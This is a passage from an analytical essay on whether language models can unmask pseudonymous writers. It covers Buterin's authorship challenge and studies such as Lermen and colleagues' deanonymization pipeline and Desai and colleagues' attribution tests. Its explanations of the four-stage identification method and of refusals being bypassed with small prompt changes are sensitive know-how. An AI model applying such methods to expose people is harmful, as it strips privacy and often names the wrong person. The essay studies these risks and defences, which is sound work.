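The "next candidate" could be another document or another author. The challenge was to find a document by a known author, so it would have been natural to rank documents, with the rewrite at 20% and the next document at 2%. But the Turkish report describes Buterin as the most likely author of the rewrite, which suggests a ranking of people, with Buterin at 20% and someone else at 2%. The 27 documents could then have been samples of the candidates' writing, or anonymous texts that each had their own list of possible authors.

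If the system ranked documents, it's possible to work out how much the text itself had to contribute. Each of 27 equally likely documents starts with a 1 in 27 chance, or odds of 1 to 26. A confidence of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio that leads from one to the other is

(1/4) ÷ (1/26) = 6.5.

That is modest evidence compared with the imaginary program in the first section, which had a ratio of 66. A larger pool would require stronger evidence to reach the same 20%.

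| Documents in the pool | Odds before reading | Likelihood ratio needed for 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 to 26 | 6.5 |
| 200 | 1 to 199 | about 50 |
| 2,000 | 1 to 1,999 | about 500 |
| 20,000 | 1 to 19,999 | about 5,000 |

If the search started with 2,000 documents, narrowing them to 27 would have improved the odds by a factor of 77, and comparing those 27 would have improved them by a further factor of 6.5. Most of the progress would therefore have come from the narrowing, which Wang does not describe.

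The figure of 6.5 assumes that the hidden document was certainly among the 27, but any shortcut that discards 1,973 documents may discard the right one. If there was only a 50% chance that Wang had kept it, each document on the shortlist would have started with a 1 in 54 chance of being the right one, and reaching 20% would have required a ratio of about 13 from the text.

Software could have done the narrowing. Zhang and Zhang (2026), *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, describes a method that starts with one anonymous text and searches tens of thousands of others for texts by the same author. A fast filter compares numerical summaries of the texts and discards those least similar to the starting text. A language model then receives the remaining texts in random groups and picks the one in each group most likely to share its author. The winners go into new groups,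 as in a knockout tournament, until a short ranked list is left.

With groups of 20, for example, 2,000 texts would shrink to 100 after one round and to five after the next. A model that kept the right text 90% of the time in each round would lose it in 19% of searches after two rounds. Zhang and Zhang run the tournament several times and combine the results as votes, so that one bad round has less effect on the result. On anonymous peer reviews, their method found texts by the same author far more often than chance would. Someone taking up Buterin's challenge could have used his signed essays as the starting texts, but there's no evidence that Wang worked this way.

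### Why the percentages don't add up to 100

The tenfold lead is puzzling if the system ranked documents. The runner-up had 2%, so the 26 losing documents had at most 52% between them, and all 27 had at most 72%. If the percentages had to add up to 100%, the losing documents would have shared 80%, an average of 3.1% each. The runner-up would have had at least that much, so the winner's 20% could have been at most 6.5 times as high.

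Rounding probably doesn't explain the difference. The winner would need at least 28% to have a tenfold lead in a closed list of 27, and few people would report that as "about 20%".

One explanation is that the system reserved at least 28% for the possibility that none of the 27 was the hidden document. That would have been sensible, because a searcher could easily miss a whole category of Ethereum writing. Researchers who study pseudonymous books face the same problem. Cortelazzo, Mikros and Tuzzi, studying a pseudonymous novelist, treated the question as one of verification because the real author might not have been among their candidates. They used a method called General Impostors, which repeatedly tests whether a disputed text is closer to a candidate's writing than to that of other authors, using a different random selection of features each time. The candidate's score is the share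 of tests won. They ran it on 150 novels and on 113 non-literary texts, with different sets of candidates, and got quite different results.

The system may instead have judged each of the 27 documents separately, estimating the probability that Buterin had written it. Those probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%, and they would leave out the fact that Buterin had told everyone there was a hidden document to find. If the rewrite had 20%, the other 26 documents had 2% each, and exactly one of the 27 was Buterin's, the odds for the rewrite would be 0.25, and the odds for the others would add up to 26 × 0.0204, or 0.53. The rewrite's chance would then be 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.53), or 32%. If the others had only 1% each, it would be 49%. So if the system judged the documents separately, and the right one was on Wang's list, the chance that his best guess was correct was considerably higher than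 20%.

A ranking of authors doesn't raise this puzzle. If Buterin had 20% and nobody else had more than 2%, the other 80% would be spread across at least 40 people, which is a plausible number of specialists. The likelihood ratio needed to reach 20% depends on who could have written the rewrite. With 100 equally likely authors, it would be about 25. But Buterin appears on more than 30 proposals in Ethereum's official list, so a reasonable searcher would consider him more likely than the others from the start. If he began five times as likely as each of the other 99, a ratio of about 5 would be enough.

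### What Buterin's confirmation added

Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a lead with 20% confidence was enough for Wang to act on. If he did have a shortlist of 27 documents, he could even have posted all 27 titles and let Buterin recognise the right one, so having it on the list mattered more than ranking it first.

The AI's analysis produced a good lead, but Buterin's confirmation was much stronger evidence than anything in the text. If he would always have confirmed the right document, and would have confirmed a wrong document once in 1,000 times, his reply multiplied the odds by 1,000, from 1:4 (20%) to 250:1 (99.6%).

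The success is at most slight evidence that the system was too cautious. A correct answer would have been three times as probable if the system's 20% answers were really right 60% of the time as it would have been if they were right 20% of the time. But Wang's entry attracted attention because it was correct. If five searchers had each submitted a different document at 20%, one of them would have been right on average even if the scores were accurate, and most people would have heard only about that one.

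The same 20% would be a poor basis for naming someone who stays silent. If the score is accurate, four of every five people named at that level are the wrong person. Their denials wouldn't help much, because the real author has good reason to deny it too. If 95% of wrongly named people and 80% of real authors would deny the claim, a denial would lower the probability only from 20% to about 17%. Silence is similarly uninformative, since many people ignore such claims whether they are true or not.

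The system rated its top answer ten times as probable as the runner-up, but it rated all the alternatives together four times as probable as the top answer. An article that reported only the tenfold lead would make the case seem much stronger than it was.

The confidence needed to publish a name depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Publishing a name at probability p does more good than harm on average only if p × benefit is greater than (1 − p) × harm. If naming the wrong person does nine times as much harm as naming the right one does good, the threshold is 90%. Raising the probability from 20% to 90% would require further evidence that is 36 times as likely if the name is right as if it is wrong. Exposing a writer who has done nothing wrong may have no benefit, in which case no probability would justify it.

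The extra evidence would have to be independent of the writing style, like the draft of *Federalist* 64 among Jay's papers. Running a second model on the same page would add little, because it would probably respond to many of the same features. Investigators with a favourite candidate may also notice mainly the evidence that fits. A columnist at Fortune (2026) blamed this kind of confirmation bias for a newspaper's disputed identification of Bitcoin's creator.

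### Reasoning or subject matter

Buterin and Wang both attributed the result to Buterin's way of reasoning, but their accounts are not independent. Buterin was describing what Wang's AI had noticed, so he had apparently read its explanation. Wang commented after the confirmation and mentioned the Chinese original, which Buterin had just revealed. Both statements may therefore come from a single explanation by the model, and that explanation may be wrong.

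The main alternative explanation is that the system ranked the rewrite first because of its topic and its links to Buterin's earlier work, then cited the style of the mathematics when asked to explain the ranking.

How well this explanation works depends on the other 26 documents. The subject could explain much of one document's tenfold lead over the next if Wang drew them from all over Ethereum, but could hardly explain it if they all dealt with privacy and cited similar work. In the previous section's example, the citation of the privacy-pools paper had a likelihood ratio of 3. Buterin's reasoning would then need a ratio of only about 2.2 to bring the combined ratio to 6.5. A habit that appears in 90% of his technical texts and 40% of other people's would be enough.

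The topic could also have mattered earlier, when a person or a program chose the 27 documents. Filters like the one in Zhang and Zhang's first stage tend to group texts by topic. If Wang compared Ethereum documents with Buterin's essays this way, the rewrite may have reached the shortlist because of its topic, even if reasoning then decided the order. His comment would then be true of the final ranking but not of the whole search.

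Buterin's fame may also explain the correct identification. The blogger dynomight asked ten AI models who had written a new, unpublished blog post. Two gave the right name, while five named the same better-known blogger. One explanation is that models name a prominent writer when they are unsure, and in Ethereum that writer is Buterin. This tendency could have produced the right answer by luck if Wang's system ranked authors. It couldn't easily explain a ranking of documents, because a general preference for Buterin would raise the scores of all 27 documents.

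A test could distinguish between these explanations by varying the author and the subject independently, and much of the material for it already exists. Kambakhsh and colleagues wrote the 2023 version of EIP-7503, which proposes the same basic idea as the rewrite, and Cui and 0xZPL later applied that idea to other tokens. Buterin has also published technical essays on many subjects besides privacy. The table gives the expected results for a system that scores how likely Buterin is to have written each text.

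| Text | If reasoning decides the score | If subject matter decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Other authors on burning and recreating ether | Low | High |
| Buterin on an unrelated technical subject | High | Low |
| The rewrite, with another specialist's style of explanation | Falls | Stays the same |
| The rewrite, without references to Buterin's work | Stays the same | Falls |

The first comparison is the easiest to run and probably the most informative. If the system also gave the 2023 text a high score, it would be doubtful that Buterin was identified by his reasoning. One such text isn't enough, because a single score can be high or low by chance. With 20 texts by other specialists on the same subject, the rewrite would score highest by chance only one time in 21.

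The results might well be mixed, because reasoning and subject matter overlap. The decision to make the privacy-pool check compulsory is part of the proposal's subject matter, but it also reflects a habit of designing systems around people's incentives. An editor giving the rewrite another specialist's style of explanation couldn't remove the reasoning behind the check without changing the proposal, but keeping it would preserve a habit the test is supposed to remove.

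The test would need a model from before July 2026 with no web access, since a newer one might have been trained on text that names the rewrite's author. The texts by other authors should also be translated and corrected in the same way as Buterin's. Otherwise the rewrite could stand out as the only translated document in the set, and the test would measure that instead of anything about how Buterin thinks.

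## Experiments that match pseudonymous accounts to people

Buterin's challenge was a single trial, but press coverage of it cited a much larger test from February. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used large language models (LLMs) to link pseudonymous accounts to real people or to other accounts of the same person.

Efforts to match anonymous accounts to people predate language models. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of film ratings could link an anonymous Netflix customer to a public profile on the film site IMDb. Their method needed a structured table of titles, scores and dates, but most of what people write online doesn't come in that form. Linking a forum account to a person therefore took a skilled investigator hours, which was too long to be worthwhile for most people's accounts.

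### Searching the open web

The most direct experiment used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their public biographies. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. An AI agent then used the summary to search the web and try to name the person. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the other 87. When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. The cost was $1 to $4 per profile, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

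Results on two smaller sets of Reddit users varied with how much the users disclosed. The agent identified 13 of 25 people who posted in academic communities, with a precision of 72%. It identified only 9 of 36 software engineers who had asked for feedback on their CVs, with a precision of 90%. Many of the engineers' other posts dealt with general software topics and never mentioned an employer or a project.

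All these people had revealed their names somewhere, so the researchers could check the answers. They had no confirmed identities for the interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, in which 125 scientists described how they used AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details, but Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues tried 33 interviews whose subjects had discussed their past research. The agent named 11 scientists, and the researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine correct, a precision of 82%. They doubted the other two because details in the transcripts contradicted the named scientists' academic profiles.

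This check catches a wrong name only if something in the transcript conflicts with it, so it could miss a wrong match to a colleague with a similar project. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of their result or Li's. Even if all their judgments are right, the sample is small, and 9 out of 11 has a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 98%.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later examined all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, most of them with people who weren't scientists. They found 43 matches (3.4%) that survived several rounds of checking. They then generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so that the right answers were known. The five best of 15 model set-ups each named the right person in 47% to 48% of these artificial interviews.

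In six set-ups, keeping only the names that the models themselves labelled high-confidence raised precision from between 18% and 45% to between 89% and 97%. But the labels meant different things in different models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only 44% of the time when it rated its confidence as "high", compared with 97% for "very high".

### Four stages

A web agent's success depends partly on a search engine that outsiders can't examine. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a fixed four-stage procedure and ran it on closed collections of accounts.

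1. Extract: a language model condenses a user's posts into a list of facts, such as a city, a profession or an unusual hobby.
2. Search: as in Zhang and Zhang's first stage, software compares numerical summaries, called embeddings, and finds the candidates closest to the person in question.
3. Reason: a language model compares the closest candidates, 15 or 100 of them depending on the experiment, and picks the most likely match.
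4. Calibrate: the system ranks its matches by confidence and reports only those above a chosen threshold.

In one experiment, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. In another, they split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later part, discarded a year of comments in between, and matched 5,000 earlier parts against 10,000 later ones. The table shows recall at two levels of precision. The classical method is adapted from Narayanan and Shmatikov's.

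| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit over time, 90% precision | Reddit over time, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With reasoning and a tournament | not tested | not tested | 67.3% | 38.4% |

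Embedding search is good at narrowing down the candidates but poor at picking the right one. On Reddit, it ranked the right candidate first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time. Reasoning recovered many of the matches that search had ranked too low. On Hacker News, reasoning also provided the confidence scores, and recall at 99% precision rose tenfold.

The tournament in the last row is a calibration method. A model compares proposed matches in pairs and picks the more plausible one each time, and many such comparisons produce a ranking. This requires a large batch of people to identify, so it wouldn't help someone looking for a single author. It also lowered recall in an experiment on film reviews, where the comparisons used a weaker model than the one that had produced the confidence scores.

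The 45.1% is a rough figure. It corresponds to about 445 correct matches and only four wrong ones, so one or two more errors could change the threshold considerably. In a separate analysis of pool size, the same paper gives 33.0% for 89,000 accounts at the same precision.

### Careers and film tastes

Recall was far lower when the only clues were opinions about films. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in both a large general community and at least one of five smaller ones, and tried to match each user's posts in the large community to their posts in the smaller ones. They found 8.5% of the matches at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, where the classical method found almost none.

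The film pool was about nine times smaller than the Hacker News pool, so its size can't explain the difference. The film posts contained less identifying evidence. With 89,000 candidates, the odds that a given candidate is the right person start at about 1 to 89,000, and a match needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 8.8 million to reach 99% probability. Five independent facts would be enough if each were true of one person in 25, because 25^5 is about 9.8 million. A career history can include a city, an employer, a university, a speciality and a former job, although these facts are not fully independent.

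For the films, the odds start at about 1 to 9,780, and reaching a 99% probability takes a ratio of about 970,000. A film that one user in 100 discusses contributes a ratio of at most 100, and 48% of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. Agreement about a particular scene or actor can add to this, but often there isn't much to compare. People who post more under a pseudonym are easier to find, even if each post reveals very little. At 90% precision, recall rose from 3.1% for users with one shared film to 48.1% for those with ten or more.

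### Larger pools and missing matches

Recall fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew. At 90% precision, the full procedure, with reasoning, found 68.3% of the Hacker News accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. Recall with search alone dropped from 47.6% to 26.6%. The full procedure's recall fell by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool, and Lermen and colleagues project that it would be 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. The second projection is little more than a guess, because it is for a pool over 1,000 times larger than any they tested.

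These tests guaranteed that the right account was in the pool. Real searchers, including those in Buterin's challenge, rarely have that assurance. If π is the prior probability that a person has a match in the pool, then

precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F).

R is recall, W is the share of people with a match for whom the system picks the wrong candidate, and F is the share of people without a match for whom it picks any candidate. The table uses invented values of 40% for R, 2% for W and 1% for F.

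| Prior probability of a match (π) | Precision |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 28% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% |

A stricter threshold can restore precision but lowers recall. Lermen and colleagues report that their system could still find at least 9% of matches at 90% precision when only one Reddit user in 10,000 had a match. Their data are too limited to support that claim. By the formula, F would have to be no more than about one in a million, but they tested only 5,000 users without a match. The result implies that the system made no false match among those 5,000 at the chosen threshold, which is compatible with an F of up to about 0.06%. An F that high would reduce precision to 1.5%.

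### People who weren't hiding

To score the system, the researchers needed people whose accounts they could already link, which ruled out anyone who had hidden the link successfully. The Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles themselves. Deleting those links still left years of posts by people who had no reason to avoid naming an employer, a university or a colleague. A careful pseudonymous writer would leave out such details or change them.

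The Reddit experiments don't depend on users who gave their names, but both parts of each history come from one account. This is a weakness because someone with a public account and a secret one may behave differently on each. In the experiment that divided comments by date, each part also had at least 100 comments.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their recall figures may be too high for these reasons. A reader of *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a forum post about the study, raised the same objection and asked for tests on people who were trying to stay anonymous. Another reader thought the scientists' interviews came closest to a proper test, since Anthropic had redacted them. Wen and Li's artificial interviews don't solve the problem, because they are based on people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit.

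The researchers reply that the false positive rate should carry over to real cases, because they see no reason why a well-calibrated system would make more wrong guesses about average internet users than about the people they tested. That is plausible, but each guess might still be less trustworthy. In the Hacker News experiment at 99% precision, the system would name about 451 of every 1,000 people correctly and four or five wrongly. If careful writers reduced the correct answers to 20 and the number of wrong ones stayed the same, precision would fall to about 81%. A writer who invented personal details might also cause more wrong answers by making the account resemble someone else's.

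Training data could have inflated the results too, since the models had probably seen many of the Hacker News and Reddit posts. The researchers suspect that LinkedIn profiles were not in the training data, and they note that more reasoning improved the results, which memory alone wouldn't explain. Memory can still contribute a good deal, since three models in Wen and Li's tests named the right person in 15% to 28% of interviews without any web search.

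### Life histories and one technical text

Like Buterin's challenge, the LinkedIn experiment starts with a known person and looks for their hidden writing, but the clues are very different. Lermen and colleagues mainly match facts that people disclose over many posts. They even instructed the model to leave out an "analytical tone" when summarising Reddit users, as too common to be useful. The new prose in the EIP-7503 rewrite is short and has hardly any personal detail.

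Buterin and Wang think the AI recognised a way of reasoning, a kind of clue that Lermen and colleagues did not measure. Buterin's case is closer to their experiments if the AI identified him from the subject and the citations, because the extraction stage collects such interests. Under either explanation, a better comparison is with tests in which a model names the author of a single text, like those by Desai and colleagues.

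The calibration stage would also have suppressed Wang's answer, because a system set to 90% precision doesn't report a match with 20% confidence if the confidence score is accurate. The study's recall figures therefore leave out weak leads like the one that solved the challenge, and may underestimate the risk when somebody can check a guess by other means.

### The cost of an investigation

Lermen and colleagues argue that scattered personal details used to be safe in practice because collecting them took too long, and that language models now do much of that work for a few dollars' worth of computing. They don't argue that the models notice things a skilled investigator would miss.

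Their claim that the agent saves hours of human work was an estimate. In December, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues compared an agent with professional investigators for *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026). The agent matched the investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost when answering intrusive questions about consenting volunteers. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, three investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about seven people. The investigators, who could use AI, scored 55% after about four hours, at an average cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78% for $70.

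The test had a small sample of seven volunteers and covered only online research, not interviews or visits. Three of the four authors had also worked on the February study, so this is not an independent replication. But the volunteers could confirm private facts that outsiders could not check. 爱范儿 reports that the agent found anonymous social media accounts that some volunteers had used for years.

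The agent also wrote longer dossiers on about 140 volunteers, at about $100 each. Volunteers who read their own dossiers rated them as highly accurate, and their median estimate of how long a person would need to do the same work was 30 hours. But 97% of these readers found at least one error. In one case, a family had set up a Facebook account for its cat, and the agent took the cat to be the volunteer's sister. A reader who doesn't know the person has no easy way to spot such mistakes among thousands of words of accurate detail.

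### Safeguards and their limits

Lermen considers restricting access to data the most effective short-term defence. Platforms could limit how fast outsiders download users' posts, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. These measures make a search harder but can't remove copies that others have already made. The experiment on Reddit comments from different periods, for example, used existing public archives. Such restrictions would not have protected Buterin, whose text is in a public repository.

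AI companies could train models to refuse requests to identify people, and monitor for misuse. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about both. Each step of their procedure (summarising, searching and ranking) looks like ordinary use. Some agents refused to help, but small changes to the instructions got around the refusals. Anyone can also download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it where no company can monitor it.

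In Wen and Li's experiments, adding privacy instructions cut the models' accuracy on a sample of interviews from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already retrieved it during its search, so anyone with access to the search record could still find it. Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that models can identify people even during a harmless analysis, so a filter for malicious requests would miss some cases. According to 爱范儿, Paleka and colleagues want companies to test models for invasive profiling before release, as they do for hacking.

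Lermen and colleagues suggest that organisations have AI agents try to identify the subjects of interviews or other personal texts before publishing them. Removing names is not enough to prevent identification. Wen and Li masked names and other specific references in a sample of interviews whose subjects models had identified, and at least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of them.

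Lermen recommends that people with pseudonymous accounts ask whether a team of smart investigators could identify them from their posts. A city, a job, a conference and a hobby may together fit only one person. Rewriting the prose, as Buterin did, offers little protection against a method that matches facts. Disclosing less would not have helped him much either, because a technical proposal has to explain its reasoning.

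The same techniques could help fact-checkers and journalists find propaganda accounts that belong to one organisation, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. The article attributes this view to researchers, though neither the paper by Lermen and colleagues nor Lermen's post mentions it. The Reddit experiments give the idea some support, since models linked two sets of posts by the same person. But those people were mostly describing their real lives, so the same facts appeared in both sets. A propagandist can invent a different life for each account, and several employees may share an account.

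Investigators would also have to start from a low probability that any two accounts are connected, because most accounts that repeat the same political message belong to unconnected people. They would need more evidence, and existing tools such as Botometer, which looks for suspicious patterns in how accounts behave, might supply some of it.

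## Tests in which a model names the author of a single text

Lermen and colleagues gave their models a whole posting history, along with a search engine or a pool of candidates. A simpler test is to paste one text into a model and ask who wrote it. The model can then use only the text and whatever it learned in training.

### Informal tests in spring 2026

Kelsey Piper, who warned about anonymity shortly before Buterin's challenge, keeps unpublished drafts to test new models. In April 2026 she used them on Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7. Her article about the tests in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that Claude named her from 125 words of a draft column about a television series. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

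The amount of text Claude needed to name the author varied with the passage, and one from a fantasy novel took about 500 words. Published accounts give different lengths. The subtitle of Piper's article gives 150 words, and Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude succeeded every time with snippets of that size. SFist's *writer discovers claude opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) quotes a post by Piper that mentions samples of 1,000 words.

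Claude named Piper as the author of the old college application essay, a school progress report and a film review. ChatGPT also recognised Piper as the author of the essay and the review, but attributed the report to another writer. Gemini got neither the report nor the review right.

To rule out a leak from her account, Piper used incognito mode with no saved memory, asked a friend to repeat the tests on his computer, and ran them through the API, the interface that programmers use instead of the chat app. The results were the same. Saved preferences did affect one reader's results. The reader's first attempts produced various other writers, most of whom were on a list in those preferences. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

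Claude needed longer passages to recognise the columnist Megan McArdle from her fiction. According to the excerpt from her column in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), it took 1,441 words of an unpublished romance novel and 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel, but as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother. McArdle had removed some of the most specific biographical details, but a eulogy is mostly about one family, so the remaining facts may have helped as much as style. Semafor's Tom Chivers got the same result as Piper with part of his 2019 book, but this is weaker evidence because the passage may have been in Claude's training data with his name attached.

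In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger jefftk (2026) gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini three short passages of his writing, including one of only 55 words about a family gathering. All three models named him from every passage. None of them recognised him in four drafts of college application essays from 2003, although these were 332 to 602 words long. Piper's old essay may have been easier to identify because it describes a debating competition, and she acknowledges that Claude could have reasoned from that.

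Claude couldn't identify Piper's friends who have no substantial public writing. Given one friend's messages from a private chat channel, it named two other members of the channel, one of whom was Piper. Given another friend's text, it named a different friend. Piper attributes these wrong guesses to people picking up habits of style from their social circle.

In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills draws a less alarming conclusion from the same mistakes, arguing that a model that recognises a subculture's style names that subculture's best-known writer, in this case Piper. Mills has blogged for years under a real name, yet Claude failed to identify Mills even from the full text of a recent post that accidentally included the blog's title. The wrong answers in dynomight's test also fit this view. One of Piper's readers suspected that her earlier rounds of the guessing game had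 entered the training data, so the question itself prompted Claude to name her. That might explain why Claude gave her name for a friend's messages, but not why it recognised McArdle.

A model can sometimes identify a writer who isn't famous. *claude knows who you are*, a forum post by a self-described minor internet personality, reports that Claude reliably named the writer from two new paragraphs about a martial art they had hardly mentioned online. Readers who tried the same thing had mixed results. One counted four successes and four failures, and thought the subject matter explained the successes.

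These tests show that the ability exists, but they can't show how common it is. The testers chose their own passages, and writers have more reason to publish a result when Claude recognises them than when it doesn't.

### A test with 18,677 texts

In November 2026, Desai and colleagues asked five models to name each text's author, list clues with quotations, and give a level of confidence. They gave the models no writing samples for comparison. The researchers removed bylines and other direct identifiers from the texts but kept indirect clues, such as citations of a writer's own work.

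They ran nearly all the tests through the API. In an early trial through a coding app, Claude had quoted the account holder's email address when attributing a text that person had written. The app also made refusals more common. When asked a one-line question about each of 500 Reddit comments, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right account 157 times through the API and 22 times through the app. Some failures in informal tests may therefore be refusals to answer.

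The largest of the six collections held the 15,136 reviews that 3,342 reviewers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The table covers four of the collections and shows the share of texts for which each model named the right author. For research papers, naming any co-author counts as correct.

| Model | ICML reviews | Reddit comments | Fiction | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
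| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% | 31% | 32% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 17% | 20% | 35% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% | 10% | 19% | 32% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% | 5% | 23% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% | 5% | 2% | 8% |

In the ICML figures, a guess counts as correct even if the name differs slightly, such as by a missing middle name. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 would score 50%. Picking at random from the full list of reviewers would be right about 0.03% of the time.

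The models can't have recalled the ICML reviews from training, because the conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names. They must have connected the reviews with something they had learned about the reviewers elsewhere, probably from published papers. The Reddit comments, stories and papers were public, but they appeared online after Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026.

A model can still sometimes guess who wrote a new text from its subject. To measure this, the researchers took 34 recent papers that an AI detector had judged to be human-written and asked Opus 5.5 to name two people who worked on each paper's topic. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases when given five keywords, and in 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model named one in 76% of cases. Topic therefore accounts for much of the success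 with papers, but little of it with peer reviews. Given the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, the model named the right reviewer only 2% of the time, compared with 28% when given the review itself. The researchers used public reviews for this comparison because their ethics approval didn't cover further experiments on the ICML ones.

The comparison doesn't isolate style, because a full text also contains its author's opinions, expertise and favourite references. In one public review, the reviewer mentions being "primarily a wellbeing researcher". Fable 5.2 named the reviewer correctly and gave as evidence that remark, a specialist view of economic growth and happiness, and British spelling with slightly non-native syntax. Citations of the reviewer's own work are an even stronger clue. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the public reviews that contained them and in 17% of the others.

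The study's best-known Reddit figure, 69%, covers only accounts with more than 500 posts and comments in the same community over a year. Those accounts wrote 165 of the 1,258 comments. Fable 5.2's accuracy was 13% for accounts with 1 to 50 contributions and 2% for those with none. Accuracy also varied by community, from 79% in a C++ programming community to 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers suggest that AI companies may train more heavily on programming discussions. A correct answer is a username, which doesn't reveal the person behind it but would lead an investigator to the account's other posts.

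### Familiar and unfamiliar writers

The best predictor of success was the model's own rating of how well it knew the author. The researchers gave a model only a name or username, asked for a rating from 0 to 3, and averaged two answers. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. In pairs of Reddit accounts where Opus 5.5 had identified only one, it rated the identified account higher about 89% of the time. The identified account was the more active one only about 78% of the time.

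Desai and colleagues tested the link between familiarity and training data using Dolma, an open collection of training text, as a substitute for the models' own. They counted how often each ICML reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference. This count correlated at 0.31 with Fable 5.2's success on that reviewer's texts, compared with 0.13 for the reviewer's number of published papers and 0.11 for citations. The 0.31 correlation is modest, but Dolma may differ a good deal from Anthropic's training data.

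Mills's argument suggests another explanation, that familiarity could predict success even if the model recognised nobody. A model that gave a famous novelist's name for every literary story would be right about all of that novelist's stories and wrong about everyone else's. An experiment with imitations makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Opus 5.5 received only a username and a community and wrote two comments in that person's style. It then guessed who wrote the comments without knowing their source. Among accounts it rated as familiar, it named the intended person from at least one imitation for 45% of those it had identified from real comments and 4% of those it had not. The model seems to have learned recognisable writing habits for some people but little more than a name for others.

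The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so they might not fool a human reader. They could still mislead someone who relies on a model to name an author. A hostile person could post an imitation of another writer, and the model could wrongly name that writer as the author.

Letting a model reason longer before answering helped most when it had only a little information about the person. The table shows the share of Reddit comments that two models attributed correctly at their lowest and highest reasoning settings.

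| Model's familiarity with the account | Fable 5.2, low effort | Fable 5.2, maximum | Opus 5.5, low effort | Opus 5.5, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| A little | 8% | 38% | 11% | 34% |
| Moderate | 70% | 85% | 61% | 76% |
| High | 88% | 89% | 76% | 88% |

Extra reasoning seems to help a model retrieve faint memories, much as it does with rare facts. The rise from 8% to 38% is imprecise because it is based on only the 19 accounts that were a little familiar to Fable 5.2. Even so, a model that fails to name a writer in a quick attempt may succeed in a longer, more expensive one.

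The results for obscure writers match what Piper and Mills found. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of stories by people with no profile on the book site Goodreads, half of those by authors with 1,000 to 10,000 ratings there, and all 34 by authors with more than 10,000 ratings. In another test, six researchers contributed their own confidential reviews. Opus 5.5 identified the author of 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior researchers and 23% of those by the other four.

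### Wrong names

The prompt told the models to give their best answer even when they were unsure, so roughly two-thirds of Fable 5.2's answers about the public texts named the wrong person. Its stated confidence was a good guide to which answers were wrong. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were right. These figures imply that only about 7% of its less confident answers were right.

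A given level of stated confidence corresponds to different accuracy in different models. When the models stated a confidence of 25% or more, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, and Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol were each right just over half the time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated that much confidence in 72% of its answers, and 7% of those answers were right.

The best models rarely made confident mistakes. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, Argon in 3.3% and DeepSeek in 5.1%. But a company that ran 10,000 anonymous posts through Fable 5.2 would get about 30 such errors, and nothing in the answers would distinguish them from the correct ones.

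Asking a model the same question again only partly checks its answer. Fable 5.2 judged 1,240 Reddit comments five times each and gave the same answer every time for 404 of them. Those answers were right for 310 comments (77%) and wrong for 94. An investigator who treated five matching answers as five separate pieces of evidence would be far too sure of the name.

### Explanations of a guess

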